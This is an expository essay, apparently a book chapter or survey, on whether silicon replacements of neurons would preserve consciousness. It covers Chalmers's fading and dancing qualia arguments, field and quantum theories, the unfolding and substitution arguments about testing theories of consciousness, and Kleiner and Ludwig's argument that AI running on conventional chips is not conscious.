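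A brain can be described coarsely, as a system of two hemispheres, or in finer detail. Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. The Aunt Bertha machine is therefore not a counterexample, because it matches a person's replies but not the organisation that produces them. If something besides neurons also affects how the brain works, the surgeons have to replace that too. Chalmers mentions glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, and the same reasoning would apply to an electromagnetic field that affects when neurons fire.

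Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He sees no contradiction in a silicon duplicate that feels nothing, but people can also imagine a world where relativity is false, and that isn't evidence against relativity. It isn't logically necessary that brains produce experience, so it can't be logically necessary that their duplicates do. He therefore claims only that the alternatives to his principle are implausible.

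### Fading qualia

Suppose a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, feels nothing. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot in small steps, without his behaviour ever changing. The first chip replaces a single neuron, and converters translate the electrical and chemical signals around it into digital ones and back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. As the silicon regions grow, biochemistry remains only at their edges, until none is left.

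At some point during the replacement, his experience has to disappear. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron ends a rich experience entirely. The surgeons could then switch between that neuron and its chip, and his whole field of experience would vanish and return each time. They might even trace the difference to a few molecules. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because the known fundamental laws contain no such jumps and any particular breaking point would be arbitrary.

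The alternative is that experience fades. He imagines Joe, who is halfway through the operation and watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his throbbing headache has become a twinge. Yet he praises the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and believes what he says. (He can't be silently horrified, as Searle's patient is, because his brain's pattern of signals hasn't changed.)

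Chalmers objects that Joe would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. In familiar cases, people's abilities fade along with their experience. Someone dozing off, for instance, doesn't insist on being wide awake. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded at all, which would mean that Robot is conscious too.

The same steps would work with tiny people in place of chips. These people could gradually take over one another's jobs until a single person did everything from written notes, as Searle does in the Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that this system would be conscious, though its experiences would not belong to the person doing the work. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument proves too much. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons can produce experience.

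### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's second argument is meant to rule out the possibility that Robot is conscious but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Suppose the operation has ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. The change from red to blue is too large to consist of ten unnoticeable changes, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, although their brains differ by only a tenth.

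Surgeons now install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup circuit, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of the brain. When they flip the switch, the apple should look blue to the person instead of red, and flipping it repeatedly should make the colours "dance". But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so even while staring at the apple, the person would not pause, look startled or think anything odd had happened. Chalmers considered this even less plausible than Joe's case. The switch could also turn an experience from vivid to faint, so the argument applies to absent qualia as well.

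He keeps the circuit small because, if the switch replaced half the brain, one could say that it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He thinks 20 or 25 per cent of the brain might still be small enough. He also admits that the argument can't rule out some possibilities, such as differences too slight to notice or a duplicate whose experiences differ only because it runs at a different speed.

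Chalmers adds that the brain's molecules change constantly, so if experience depends on more than organisation, everyone's qualia may already be changing without their noticing. This worry is exaggerated, because someone who agrees with Block that the mechanism matters can say that replacing one calcium ion with another doesn't change the mechanism.

### Ruth at five stages

Suppose surgeons replace Ruth's neurons in random order throughout her brain while her tooth throbs. For field theories and Orch-OR, one can estimate how much of the proposed substrate of consciousness remains after they have replaced a share *p* of the neurons.

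If the chips produce no electromagnetic field, replacing a fraction *p* of the neurons reduces the field's strength to 1 − *p* of its original value, assuming that the neurons contribute equally. The field's total influence on the remaining neurons falls to (1 − *p*)² of its original value, because a weaker field is acting on fewer neurons. In Orch-OR, the time before collapse grows as the number of participating tubulins falls. A conscious moment that originally took 25 milliseconds would take 25 / (1 − *p*) milliseconds, provided that the brain doesn't recruit other tubulins.

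| Neurons replaced | Searle | Field theories, if the chips only calculate the field's effects | Field theories, if the chips produce the field and respond to it | Orch-OR, with ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Pain | Full field | Full field | 25 ms per moment |
| 25% | Unknown | 75% of the strength, 56% of the influence | Full field | 33 ms |
| 50% | Unknown | 50% of the strength, 25% of the influence | Full field | 50 ms |
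| 75% | Unknown | 25% of the strength, 6% of the influence | Full field | 100 ms |
| 100% | Unknown | No field, no pain | Full field, pain | No collapses, no pain |

The chips preserve what the neurons do, so only one of Searle's three outcomes, paralysis, is impossible here. Ruth's pain may stay the same or fade, and Searle considers which of these would happen an empirical question. Seth doubts that the operation could get far with chips that aren't alive. He considers artificial consciousness more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, so he would presumably be more hopeful about replacements that had to maintain themselves, as cells do.

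For field theorists, the result depends on what the chips do. If they produce a suitable field and respond to it, McFadden would expect Ruth to remain in pain throughout, as Chalmers would. If they only calculate the field's effects and pass these on to the remaining neurons, her behaviour stays the same while the field contributes less and less to producing it. She then becomes Joe, at least if her pain depends on how much the field influences. The answer is less clear on Pockett's theory, where the field's shape matters, because a field at half strength can have the same shape. Pockett would have to say whether strength matters too.

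Simpler chips might not interact with the field at all. In the earlier example of a neuron that gets half a millivolt from the field, halving the field would make the neuron fire a quarter of a millisecond late. Many such delays would change what Ruth does, and McFadden expects her to end up as an automaton. Chalmers's argument doesn't cover this case, because the chips haven't preserved her brain's organisation.

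Under Orch-OR, Ruth would go from about 40 conscious moments a second to 20 at the halfway point and 10 at three-quarters. Even these figures are optimistic, because her superpositions would have to last longer and the chips would break many of the gap junctions that are supposed to connect neurons. If Penrose is right that collapse isn't computable, ordinary chips would also start to produce the wrong outputs, and her behaviour would change at some stage that the theory doesn't specify. She might still complain about her tooth long after she had lost the ability to follow a new proof.

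Chalmers anticipates the objection that what neurons do may be uncomputable. He sees little evidence for this, but says that if it is true, no silicon duplicate is possible and his principle doesn't apply. His principle is therefore compatible with Penrose's view of ordinary chips. If collapses are merely random, however, the chips could preserve Ruth's behaviour, and Orch-OR too would imply that she ends up like Joe.

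According to IIT, Ruth's pain should survive if each chip has the same physical connections as the neuron it replaces. If one conventional computer gradually takes over the neurons' work instead, her experience should shrink or break up while she reports no change.

### What field and quantum theorists say about it

According to Conscious Entities' *Archive for January, 2005* (2005), McFadden thinks fading and absent qualia are possible, but he expects other people to notice the difference.

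One of McFadden's own thought experiments makes this hard to maintain. He imagines replacing the neurons that process a picture of an "impossible triangle", whose sides couldn't fit together in space, with people who signal by shaking hands, the last of whom announces what the picture shows. He says this network could do the same processing as the neurons and give the same report, though nobody in it would see the triangle. He concludes that a network of neurons can't see the triangle either, and that only the field can. But the network of people reports an experience correctly without having it. If it can do this for a triangle, he needs to explain why such a network couldn't do it for a toothache and everything else Ruth talks about.

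Other field theorists deny that the surgeons could make suitable chips. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, borrows Hameroff's complaint that philosophers imagine "cartoon neurons", which only add up inputs and fire. Hameroff points out that a paramecium, a single cell, can swim, learn and find a mate. Parra adds that a replacement has to be fast as well as accurate. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian isn't equivalent to one that takes milliseconds. Simulating every physical detail of a brain could take longer than the age of the universe.

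The point about speed is good, since a chip that responds late isn't a duplicate. But the chips only have to simulate whatever affects the neurons' signals, not every detail. Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Hameroff and shares Parra's interest in physical theories of consciousness, replied that the extra processes inside neurons would only require a somewhat finer simulation. Parra answered that if consciousness is a physical substrate, a simulation that leaves out the finer levels won't be that substrate. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think the chips would fail to reproduce the neurons' signals. If they reproduced the signals without producing experience, Ruth would still pass through a stage like Joe's.

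Qualia Computing's *Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral* introduces a video on the dancing qualia argument by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, whose ideas inspired Parra's post. He compares the substrate of consciousness to a hardware accelerator, a component that does a particular kind of computing much faster than a general-purpose chip. He thinks organisms talk about consciousness partly because their brains combine two very different kinds of computing. If so, replacing the accelerator with ordinary chips should slow Ruth down, which would make the switch detectable. This reply works only if no ordinary chip could match the accelerator's speed.

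### Could Ruth be wrong about her own pain?

A theorist who accepts that the chips would work has to accept either that someone like Joe is possible or that experience can vanish suddenly. Several philosophers think this is less of a problem than Chalmers does.

In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a switch that leaves the signals to the front of the brain unchanged. Introspection then receives no new information, so it isn't absurd that it would miss a real change in experience. A reader who sided with Chalmers pointed out, correctly, that Chalmers never called such a mistake a contradiction. Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that the mistake is likely, but he has explained how it could happen, which makes it less bizarre.

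According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Block goes further and denies that Joe is healthy, because the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his brain's organisation is intact, but this assumes that organisation is all that matters. Some real people are also badly wrong about their experience, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients aren't thinking rationally, whereas Joe is.

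He is right about the difference, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. The evidence that rational adults are good judges of their own experience comes from adults whose brains consist of living cells, and it may not apply to someone whose brain is half silicon. Nobody could identify a person like Joe if he existed, so the fact that nobody has met one is weak evidence that there are none.

The best-known reply to the second argument, *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998), distinguishes a change of experience from an experience of change. It calls the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the person with the silicon one SiliBob. The same apple looks red to CarboBob and blue to SiliBob, so flipping the switch changes the experience. But no one would notice the change unless SiliBob compared his experience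 of blue with CarboBob's experience of red.

Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that SiliBob can't notice the change. People remember a sight partly by reusing the mechanisms they first saw it with, and SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon. He therefore remembers the apple as always having been blue. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary switch that destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would be exactly the same if the old one had never existed, so its owner would have no reason to feel that anything had changed.

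Chalmers can respond that the original switch replaces only a small part of the brain, so the same person is there before and after. Van Heuveln and colleagues anticipate this, so they make no claim about how many people there are and ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change. Their point about memory holds whether or not the person is the same, but it implies that people could be wrong about how things looked a second ago. It also works much better for swapped colours than for fading qualia. SiliBob is right that the apple looks the same as he remembers it. But if Ruth's agony has shrunk to a twinge and she still calls it agony, she is wrong about what she feels now, whatever she remembers. This may be why Chalmers has since decided, as Mogensen notes, that fading qualia is the stronger of his arguments.

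If the switch also replaces the part of Ruth's brain that judges how she feels, a substrate theorist can say that her judgements have changed along with her pain. On Searle's view, she may even have stopped meaning anything by "It throbs", in which case she isn't making a mistake. Chalmers would object that beliefs must show up somewhere in how a brain works, and hers works as before. He can also have the surgeons replace only the part that produces the pain. But then the judging part receives the same signals as before, and Schwitzgebel's explanation applies. So a substrate theorist can explain her failure to notice wherever the switch is, but must admit that introspection can fail badly in a person who seems perfectly well.

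### Replies that suit one theory better than another

Searle and Pockett need this explanation most, because neither can assume that the chips would change what Ruth says. McFadden can use it too, but it fits his theory badly. If the part of the field that acts on her neurons faded, it would be odd for her reports to stay the same. He would do better to deny that the chips can reproduce the field's effects, though Penrose has a stronger reason to deny that they can reproduce the effects of quantum collapses.

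Mogensen offers biological naturalists a way to deny that the operation would produce someone like Joe. Suppose Ruth's pain is a pattern of brain activity. The pattern stays the same throughout the operation, but after enough replacements it becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some point nobody can say whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of someone else. Similarly, halfway through the operation there may be no fact about whether Ruth is in pain, but she never has a different, fainter pain that she misdescribes.

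This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers reject. It also requires holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of a brain-wide whole. Otherwise the surgeons could start with the neurons that register pain, and Ruth would lose her toothache without noticing, while keeping her sight and hearing. Block favours a more local theory, in which activity in one region can be conscious by itself. But Mogensen points out that such activity might not be available to introspection even in a healthy brain, which weakens Chalmers's assumption in another way.

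Field theorists can easily accept holism, since they already think that the field unites experience. They have more trouble with vagueness, because a field at half strength is still definitely a field. Vagueness is also hard to fit into Orch-OR, in which each collapse either happens or doesn't. Orch-OR's supporters could instead use a hypothesis that Mogensen mentions in passing, that ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that go unnoticed because nobody is conscious during them. If replacing three-quarters of Ruth's neurons with chips only made her collapses less frequent, she might have 10 painful moments a second instead of 40. If each one hurt as much as before, she would still be right about how her toothache feels, though not about how often she feels it.

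## Reports of experience and how each theory could be tested

If chips could replace Ruth's neurons without changing what she says, nobody could tell from her words whether she still felt her toothache. A double with chips for neurons that felt nothing would still say "It throbs", but for reasons unrelated to pain. This raises the question of whether Ruth's own words are related to her pain.

According to Searle's, McFadden's and Penrose's theories, Ruth's pain helps to produce her words. But if Pockett's field has no effect on the brain, Ruth would say the same words without the field. Poom, who also favours a field theory, accepts that a "zombie agent" could behave as if its thoughts were about things while experiencing nothing.

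Research on consciousness relies mainly on what people say and do. If a system can give all the right reports without any experience, it isn't obvious how reports could support a theory about which systems are conscious.

### Unfolding a network

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, pressed this point against theories in which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. These include IIT and recurrent processing theory, in which seeing becomes conscious when later visual areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones. Both require feedback loops. The argument has four premises.

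1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on what people report.
2. For any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Measurements of internal workings can't settle which system is conscious, because researchers are still trying to find out which workings matter.

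A theory that requires loops for consciousness is false if the feed-forward network is conscious. If the theory's supporters insist that the network isn't conscious, no experiment could prove them right or wrong, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

A network of two units, A and B, illustrates the second premise. Suppose it controls what a simple robot says about its tooth. A fires whenever the tooth sends a signal, and also one step after B fires. B fires one step after A. The robot says "ouch" each time A fires, so a single signal from the tooth goes round the loop and produces an "ouch" every second step.

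A second robot has a chain instead of a loop. C1 fires one step after the tooth sends a signal, C2 one step after C1, and so on to C4. The robot's output unit, F, fires whenever the tooth, C2 or C4 is active, and the robot says "ouch" when F fires.

| Step | Tooth | Loop | First robot | Chain | Second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signal | A | "ouch" | F | "ouch" |
| 2 | – | B | – | C1 | – |
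| 3 | – | A | "ouch" | C2, F | "ouch" |
| 4 | – | B | – | C3 | – |
| 5 | – | A | "ouch" | C4, F | "ouch" |
| 6 | – | B | – | – | – |
| 7 | – | A | "ouch" | – | – |

The robots behave identically for six steps, whatever signals the tooth sends. By the seventh step the first signal has left the chain, so keeping their behavior identical for longer requires a longer chain. According to IIT, the first robot has a little experience and the second has none.

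Unfolding a whole brain would take far more neurons than a skull can hold, but mathematicians have proved that recurrent and feed-forward networks can both approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons who replace the brain areas that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The rest of the brain receives the same signals, so the person still says that the rain is music to their ears. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses wouldn't reveal the difference, because the stimulation counts as another input, and an unfolded network could respond to it in the same way.

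They also describe a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it smells ham. Engineers start with a feed-forward network that reports seeing the cat. In the middle they insert a looped network whose structure IIT identifies with the smell of ham, followed by a feed-forward network that exactly reverses its effect on the signals. The report stays the same, and the smell of ham has no influence on it. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT undermines itself, because its axioms come from what people report about their experience and the theory implies that such reports can't be trusted.

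The fourth premise is too strong as a general rule. Researchers can count loops as evidence of consciousness without treating them as proof. If loops in the visual cortex were active whenever people reported seeing something and at no other time, that would be some reason to think loops matter for consciousness in people. The unfolded brain matches the original only in its inputs and outputs. Chalmers's principle requires a match in organisation, so he needn't accept that the unfolded brain is conscious. *Time consciousness* traces the dispute to another assumption, that perception happens in discrete moments, with an input at one time and an output at a later one.

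The unfolding argument doesn't directly challenge the substrate theories because, as Doerig and colleagues point out, unfolding leaves a network's "physical nature" unchanged. The loop and the chain could both be made of living neurons, which would satisfy Block's requirement for a biological mechanism, or both be made of chips. To challenge a substrate theory, a critic has to change the material instead of the wiring.

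### Substituting one system for another

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, give a more general argument that allows any change inside the system. They divide the data from an experiment into two parts. Internal data, such as a brain scan, go into the theory, which predicts an experience. Report data, such as words or button presses, allow the experimenters to infer an experience. The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not among those it predicts. If *i* stands for the internal data and *r* for the reports, it fails when

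inf(*r*) ∉ pred(*i*)

Applied to Ruth and a theory that requires a certain field, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ruth has the field and says that her tooth throbs. The theory predicts pain, and the experimenters infer pain.
2. Engineers substitute a double that gives the same report but has no such field. The theory now predicts no pain.
3. The report hasn't changed, so the experimenters still infer pain.
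4. The inference can't match both predictions, so the theory has failed at least one test.

One failure of this kind might only mean that one report was misleading. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data and reports can vary independently, and the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything, there is a substitution for every possible report. They conclude that either every inference from reports is then wrong or the theory is already false.

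A theorist could try to avoid the problem by defining experience as whatever a system can report. Predictions and reports would then agree whatever experimenters observed, so no experiment could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel think this applies to behaviourism and perhaps to some versions of global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replies with a proof that a broad class of functionalist theories allows no substitutions.

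The substrate theories are not exempt from the argument, because each predicts experience from something inside the system. Searle and Block accept the premise that a double might talk like Ruth without having the right mechanism. Seth expects AI to seem conscious without being conscious, so reports can also differ from his theory's predictions. If the field in Pockett's theory has no effects, turning half the neurons upside down would change the theory's prediction without changing any report. McFadden can resist the argument only by denying that a device could produce the same effects as the field.

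Kleiner and Hoel say that anyone who thinks a fast enough computer could pass the Turing test has to accept that substitutions exist, but Penrose doubted that any computer could pass it. A list of stored answers could still match Ruth's for a limited time, but Kleiner and Hoel set aside such enormous lists as less reasonable examples.

### Whose reports count

A substrate theorist can answer that Ruth's reports are good evidence and the double's are not. Kleiner and Hoel consider a version of this reply that accepts reports only from humans. They object that it would make the behaviour of every other species worthless as evidence. If an animal acted as though it were in pain and a theory predicted that it felt nothing, the animal's behaviour would not count against the theory. Researchers also study consciousness in octopuses and their relatives, whose nervous systems are very unlike ours.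 Kleiner and Hoel think substitutions probably exist within the human brain alone, especially once experimenters interfere with it.

The objection about animals works against a rule limited to humans, but Searle's rule is more flexible. He trusts his dog's behaviour because its causes resemble the causes of his own. By that standard, an octopus, which has neurons, deserves more trust than a chip double. But the rule leaves open which resemblances matter. The double's chips are connected in the same way as Ruth's neurons, and Chalmers would say this resemblance is the one that matters. A theorist who discounts the double because it lacks a field is relying on the theory being tested.

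*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) adds that researchers must fix their method of inferring experience in advance so that they can't pick whichever one suits their data. A substrate theorist can do this by stating beforehand that only reports from living brains count. The theory would then survive the substitution argument, because Kleiner and Hoel's conclusion assumes that a given report means the same thing whatever produces it. But under that rule, no test could distinguish between two theories that agree about living brains and disagree about doubles.

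### Changing the substrate in a living brain

Field and quantum theorists seem better able than Searle to say how their theories could be tested. Searle never said what the brain's causal powers were, but physicists can measure an electromagnetic field. Researchers can also change the field inside a living person's brain and ask what they experienced, without having to build a functional duplicate.

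Suppose researchers cancel the electromagnetic field around the neurons that register Ruth's toothache, and she says the throbbing has stopped. A functionalist can attribute this to a change in how her neurons fired. If electrodes keep the neurons firing as before while the field is cancelled, Ruth will say that her tooth still throbs. The functionalist will believe her, but McFadden will not, because his theory locates conscious experience in the field.

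Kleiner and Hoel compare this with research on heat. Physicists who think that temperature depends on the motion of molecules can measure the motion and, separately, measure the temperature with a thermometer. No comparable instrument measures experience. In the standard account of these experiments, the brain's physical state determines both the internal data and the reports.

Experiments can still count against a substrate theory, even if they can't show that it is the correct one. McFadden expects people to lose the ability to act deliberately if the brain's electromagnetic field stops influencing their neurons. That prediction would be false if researchers blocked the influence throughout someone's brain and the person could still plan a journey or learn a new game. Pockett's theory implies that the right field pattern is present whenever an ordinary person reports a vivid sensation,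 so a clear report without the pattern would be a serious problem for it. Seth's weak form of biological naturalism would fail if engineers built something lifeless that performed all the functions he thinks consciousness needs. The strong form is harder to test because its supporters could always say that the device lacked life.

Orch-OR makes the most specific predictions, and they concern anaesthetics. The strength of an anaesthetic gas closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil (the Meyer–Overton correlation). Wiest writes that half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane together work like one full dose, although the two gases have very different effects on an important receptor. He takes this as a sign that anaesthetics share one main target, which he thinks is the microtubule. Ma and Wang explain that if the microtubule is the target, stronger anaesthetics should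 suppress its quantum signals more, in line with the Meyer–Overton correlation. So far only a computer model has shown this. Ma and Wang want researchers to record such signals alongside ordinary brain activity in waking and anaesthetised animals. Physicists could also refute Penrose's formula for the time of collapse in experiments that don't involve a brain.

Real experiments will rarely involve the complete substitutions in Kleiner and Hoel's proof, because changing a field usually alters some reports and leaves others unchanged. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) does not settle how much partial substitutions should count against a theory.

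### Chips that can't deviate

The difficulties so far come from cases where experience changes but behaviour doesn't. In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) assume instead that experience affects what a system does, and argue that if so, AI systems running on today's computer chips are not conscious.

They call the assumption dynamical relevance. Experience is dynamically relevant if a conscious system always changes over time differently from how a theory that leaves experience out would predict. They illustrate this with a theory that predicts how a car moves from its steering and pedals. The theory will go wrong if someone puts a heavy box in the boot, so the load is dynamically relevant. The colour of the seats isn't, because changing it doesn't affect how the car moves. The argument has three premises.

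1. Engineers design and test chips to follow a specified computation exactly, and they prevent or correct anything that would make a chip deviate from it.
2. If experience is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something makes its computation deviate.
3. AI systems run on these chips.

It follows that if experience is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. The first premise describes normal practice in the chip industry. Engineers simulate a design before manufacturing it and test the finished chips. For example, they have to control electrons that leak through a transistor's insulating layer by quantum tunnelling. Some faults get through, but most are random, and Kleiner and Ludwig expect the effects of experience to be systematic.

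However, an experience might move a few electrons inside a transistor without ever turning a 0 into a 1. Kleiner and Ludwig exclude this case by definition, because they take the question of whether an AI system is conscious to be about its computation, whatever happens at lower levels. If the computation were enough for consciousness, the system would be conscious even when its electrons moved exactly as ordinary physics predicts, and dynamical relevance rules that out.

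This definition suits computational functionalists much better than substrate theorists, because a substrate theorist can imagine a chip whose experience affects its electrons but never its output. The theorem shows that the computation couldn't produce such an experience, but substrate theorists already believed that.

The premise is also harder to meet than the example of the car suggests. The load obeys ordinary physics, but it makes a difference relative to a theory that leaves out loads. McFadden's field makes a difference in the same sense, relative to a theory that includes only synapses. But the proof requires a difference relative to the most basic theory available, which Kleiner and Ludwig take to be quantum theory. McFadden's field obeys ordinary physics, so on his view a conscious brain does exactly what physics predicts. His theory therefore doesn't meet the premise as the proof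 uses it, even though he insists that experience affects behaviour.

The same is true of Searle, for whom pain is a higher-level feature of ordinary processes among neurons. Kleiner and Ludwig say that biological naturalism is compatible with dynamical relevance but doesn't require it. To meet the premise, a biological naturalist would have to claim that living brains depart from known physics. An idle electromagnetic field fails the premise on any reading. Orch-OR fits it best, because it holds that each conscious moment is a collapse of the kind Penrose proposed, which departs from standard quantum theory. Kleiner and Ludwig allow that a quantum computer might escape their theorem if consciousness is connected with measurement, since nobody yet knows how engineers would verify such a machine. That agrees with Orch-OR, which implies that a device would be conscious if it used collapses as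 the brain does.

Kleiner and Ludwig defend the premise by appealing to reports. In a typical experiment, someone presses a button to show whether she saw a faint image. If seeing it consciously made no physical difference, they argue, researchers could learn nothing about her experience from the button press. In an earlier version, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), they called this a very good reason, "if not compelling", to accept the premise. In 2024 they said only that the premise is plausible and that they had not established it.

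The more cautious wording is right, because one thing can be evidence of another without being its effect. Ruth's dentist can infer from her swollen jaw that she is probably in pain, even though an infection caused both the swelling and the pain. In the same way, a process in her brain might produce both her experience and her report of it. Pockett could give this explanation for an idle field. The link between experience and report would then be reliable in ordinary people, although nobody could check it independently.

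If dynamical relevance is true, an AI system that says it is conscious can't be saying so because it is conscious. Ruth's chip double could still behave as she does if the copying argument is right, because its program can reproduce the effects of her experience without violating the chips' specification. Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem would then imply that the double is a functional zombie.

### Wiest on what experience does

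Wiest wants to explain how consciousness could have evolved. If experience does nothing, natural selection can't have favoured it, and it would be an enormous coincidence that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good. He calls this the epiphenomenalism problem and argues that a quantum theory, unlike a classical one, can solve it.

Wiest thinks that in classical physics, everything a large-scale object does can be predicted from its parts alone. Someone who tracked every air molecule in a tornado as it pushed its neighbours, for example, could predict all the damage without mentioning the tornado. The same would be true of a pattern of firing neurons and of McFadden's field. If Ruth's unified experience corresponded to one of these large-scale objects, it would have no effects of its own.

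When physicists measure entangled particles kilometres apart, the results agree in ways that no theory of separate particles influencing only their neighbours can explain. The entangled state is a physical whole with effects of its own. Wiest proposes that Ruth's experience is unified because it corresponds to such a state in her microtubules, which shows its unity when it collapses. Natural selection could favour brains that used entanglement, because it could increase how much they remember. A standard classical model of memory with 100 neurons reliably stores only 15 or 20 patterns, and a quantum version could in theory store exponentially more.

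So far this explains why an entangled state might be useful, but not why it should matter that the state is conscious. Wiest holds that all matter has a basic mental property, which becomes experience when matter is suitably organised, and that this property neither affects physical properties nor is affected by them. On his view, the collapse in Ruth's microtubules helps to make her say "It throbs", while the throbbing only accompanies the collapse.

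Wiest anticipates the objection that the same entangled state could perform the same function without any experience. He replies that such a zombie is impossible in his theory, which postulates that matter has a mental property. He compares a physical system without that property to "a physical system without any position in space". He admits that people may still be able to conceive of the zombie, but he thinks this reflects incomplete knowledge and matters less than explaining evolution.

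He rules out philosophical zombies, which are exact physical copies. His postulate does not rule out functional zombies, because a double made of chips has no entangled state in microtubules and might do the same job in another way. The limits of one classical model of memory do not rule them out either, because an ordinary computer can store far more than 20 patterns.

The postulate also gives experience no causal role. Wiest calls the tornado epiphenomenal because leaving it out of the description changes no prediction. His mental property is epiphenomenal by the same test, since his theory would predict the same behaviour and the same course of evolution without it, as long as the entangled states and their collapses remained. A classical theorist could also add a postulate that certain patterns of neural firing are always conscious. Wiest would object that those patterns aren't real wholes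 and so can't match the unity of experience. That objection may be a reason to prefer a quantum account of unity, but it doesn't help explain what experience does.

Wiest's principle links the unity of an experience to the unity of a quantum state, but it doesn't specify which states should hurt. In his own example, an entangled state makes people pull their hands out of a fire. If that state felt delightful, they would pull their hands out just as fast, and natural selection would favour the state just as strongly. Ma and Wang consider the principle an important step, but they note that it largely leaves unexplained the particular quality of experiences and whether they feel good or bad.

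Wiest mentions two other ways to understand causation in his theory. A single underlying reality with both physical and mental properties might do all the causing, or the mental properties might do it all, with physics describing them from outside. On either view, Ruth's pain could help cause her to speak. But McFadden could say the same about a field, and Searle about neurons, so the solution would not depend on entanglement.
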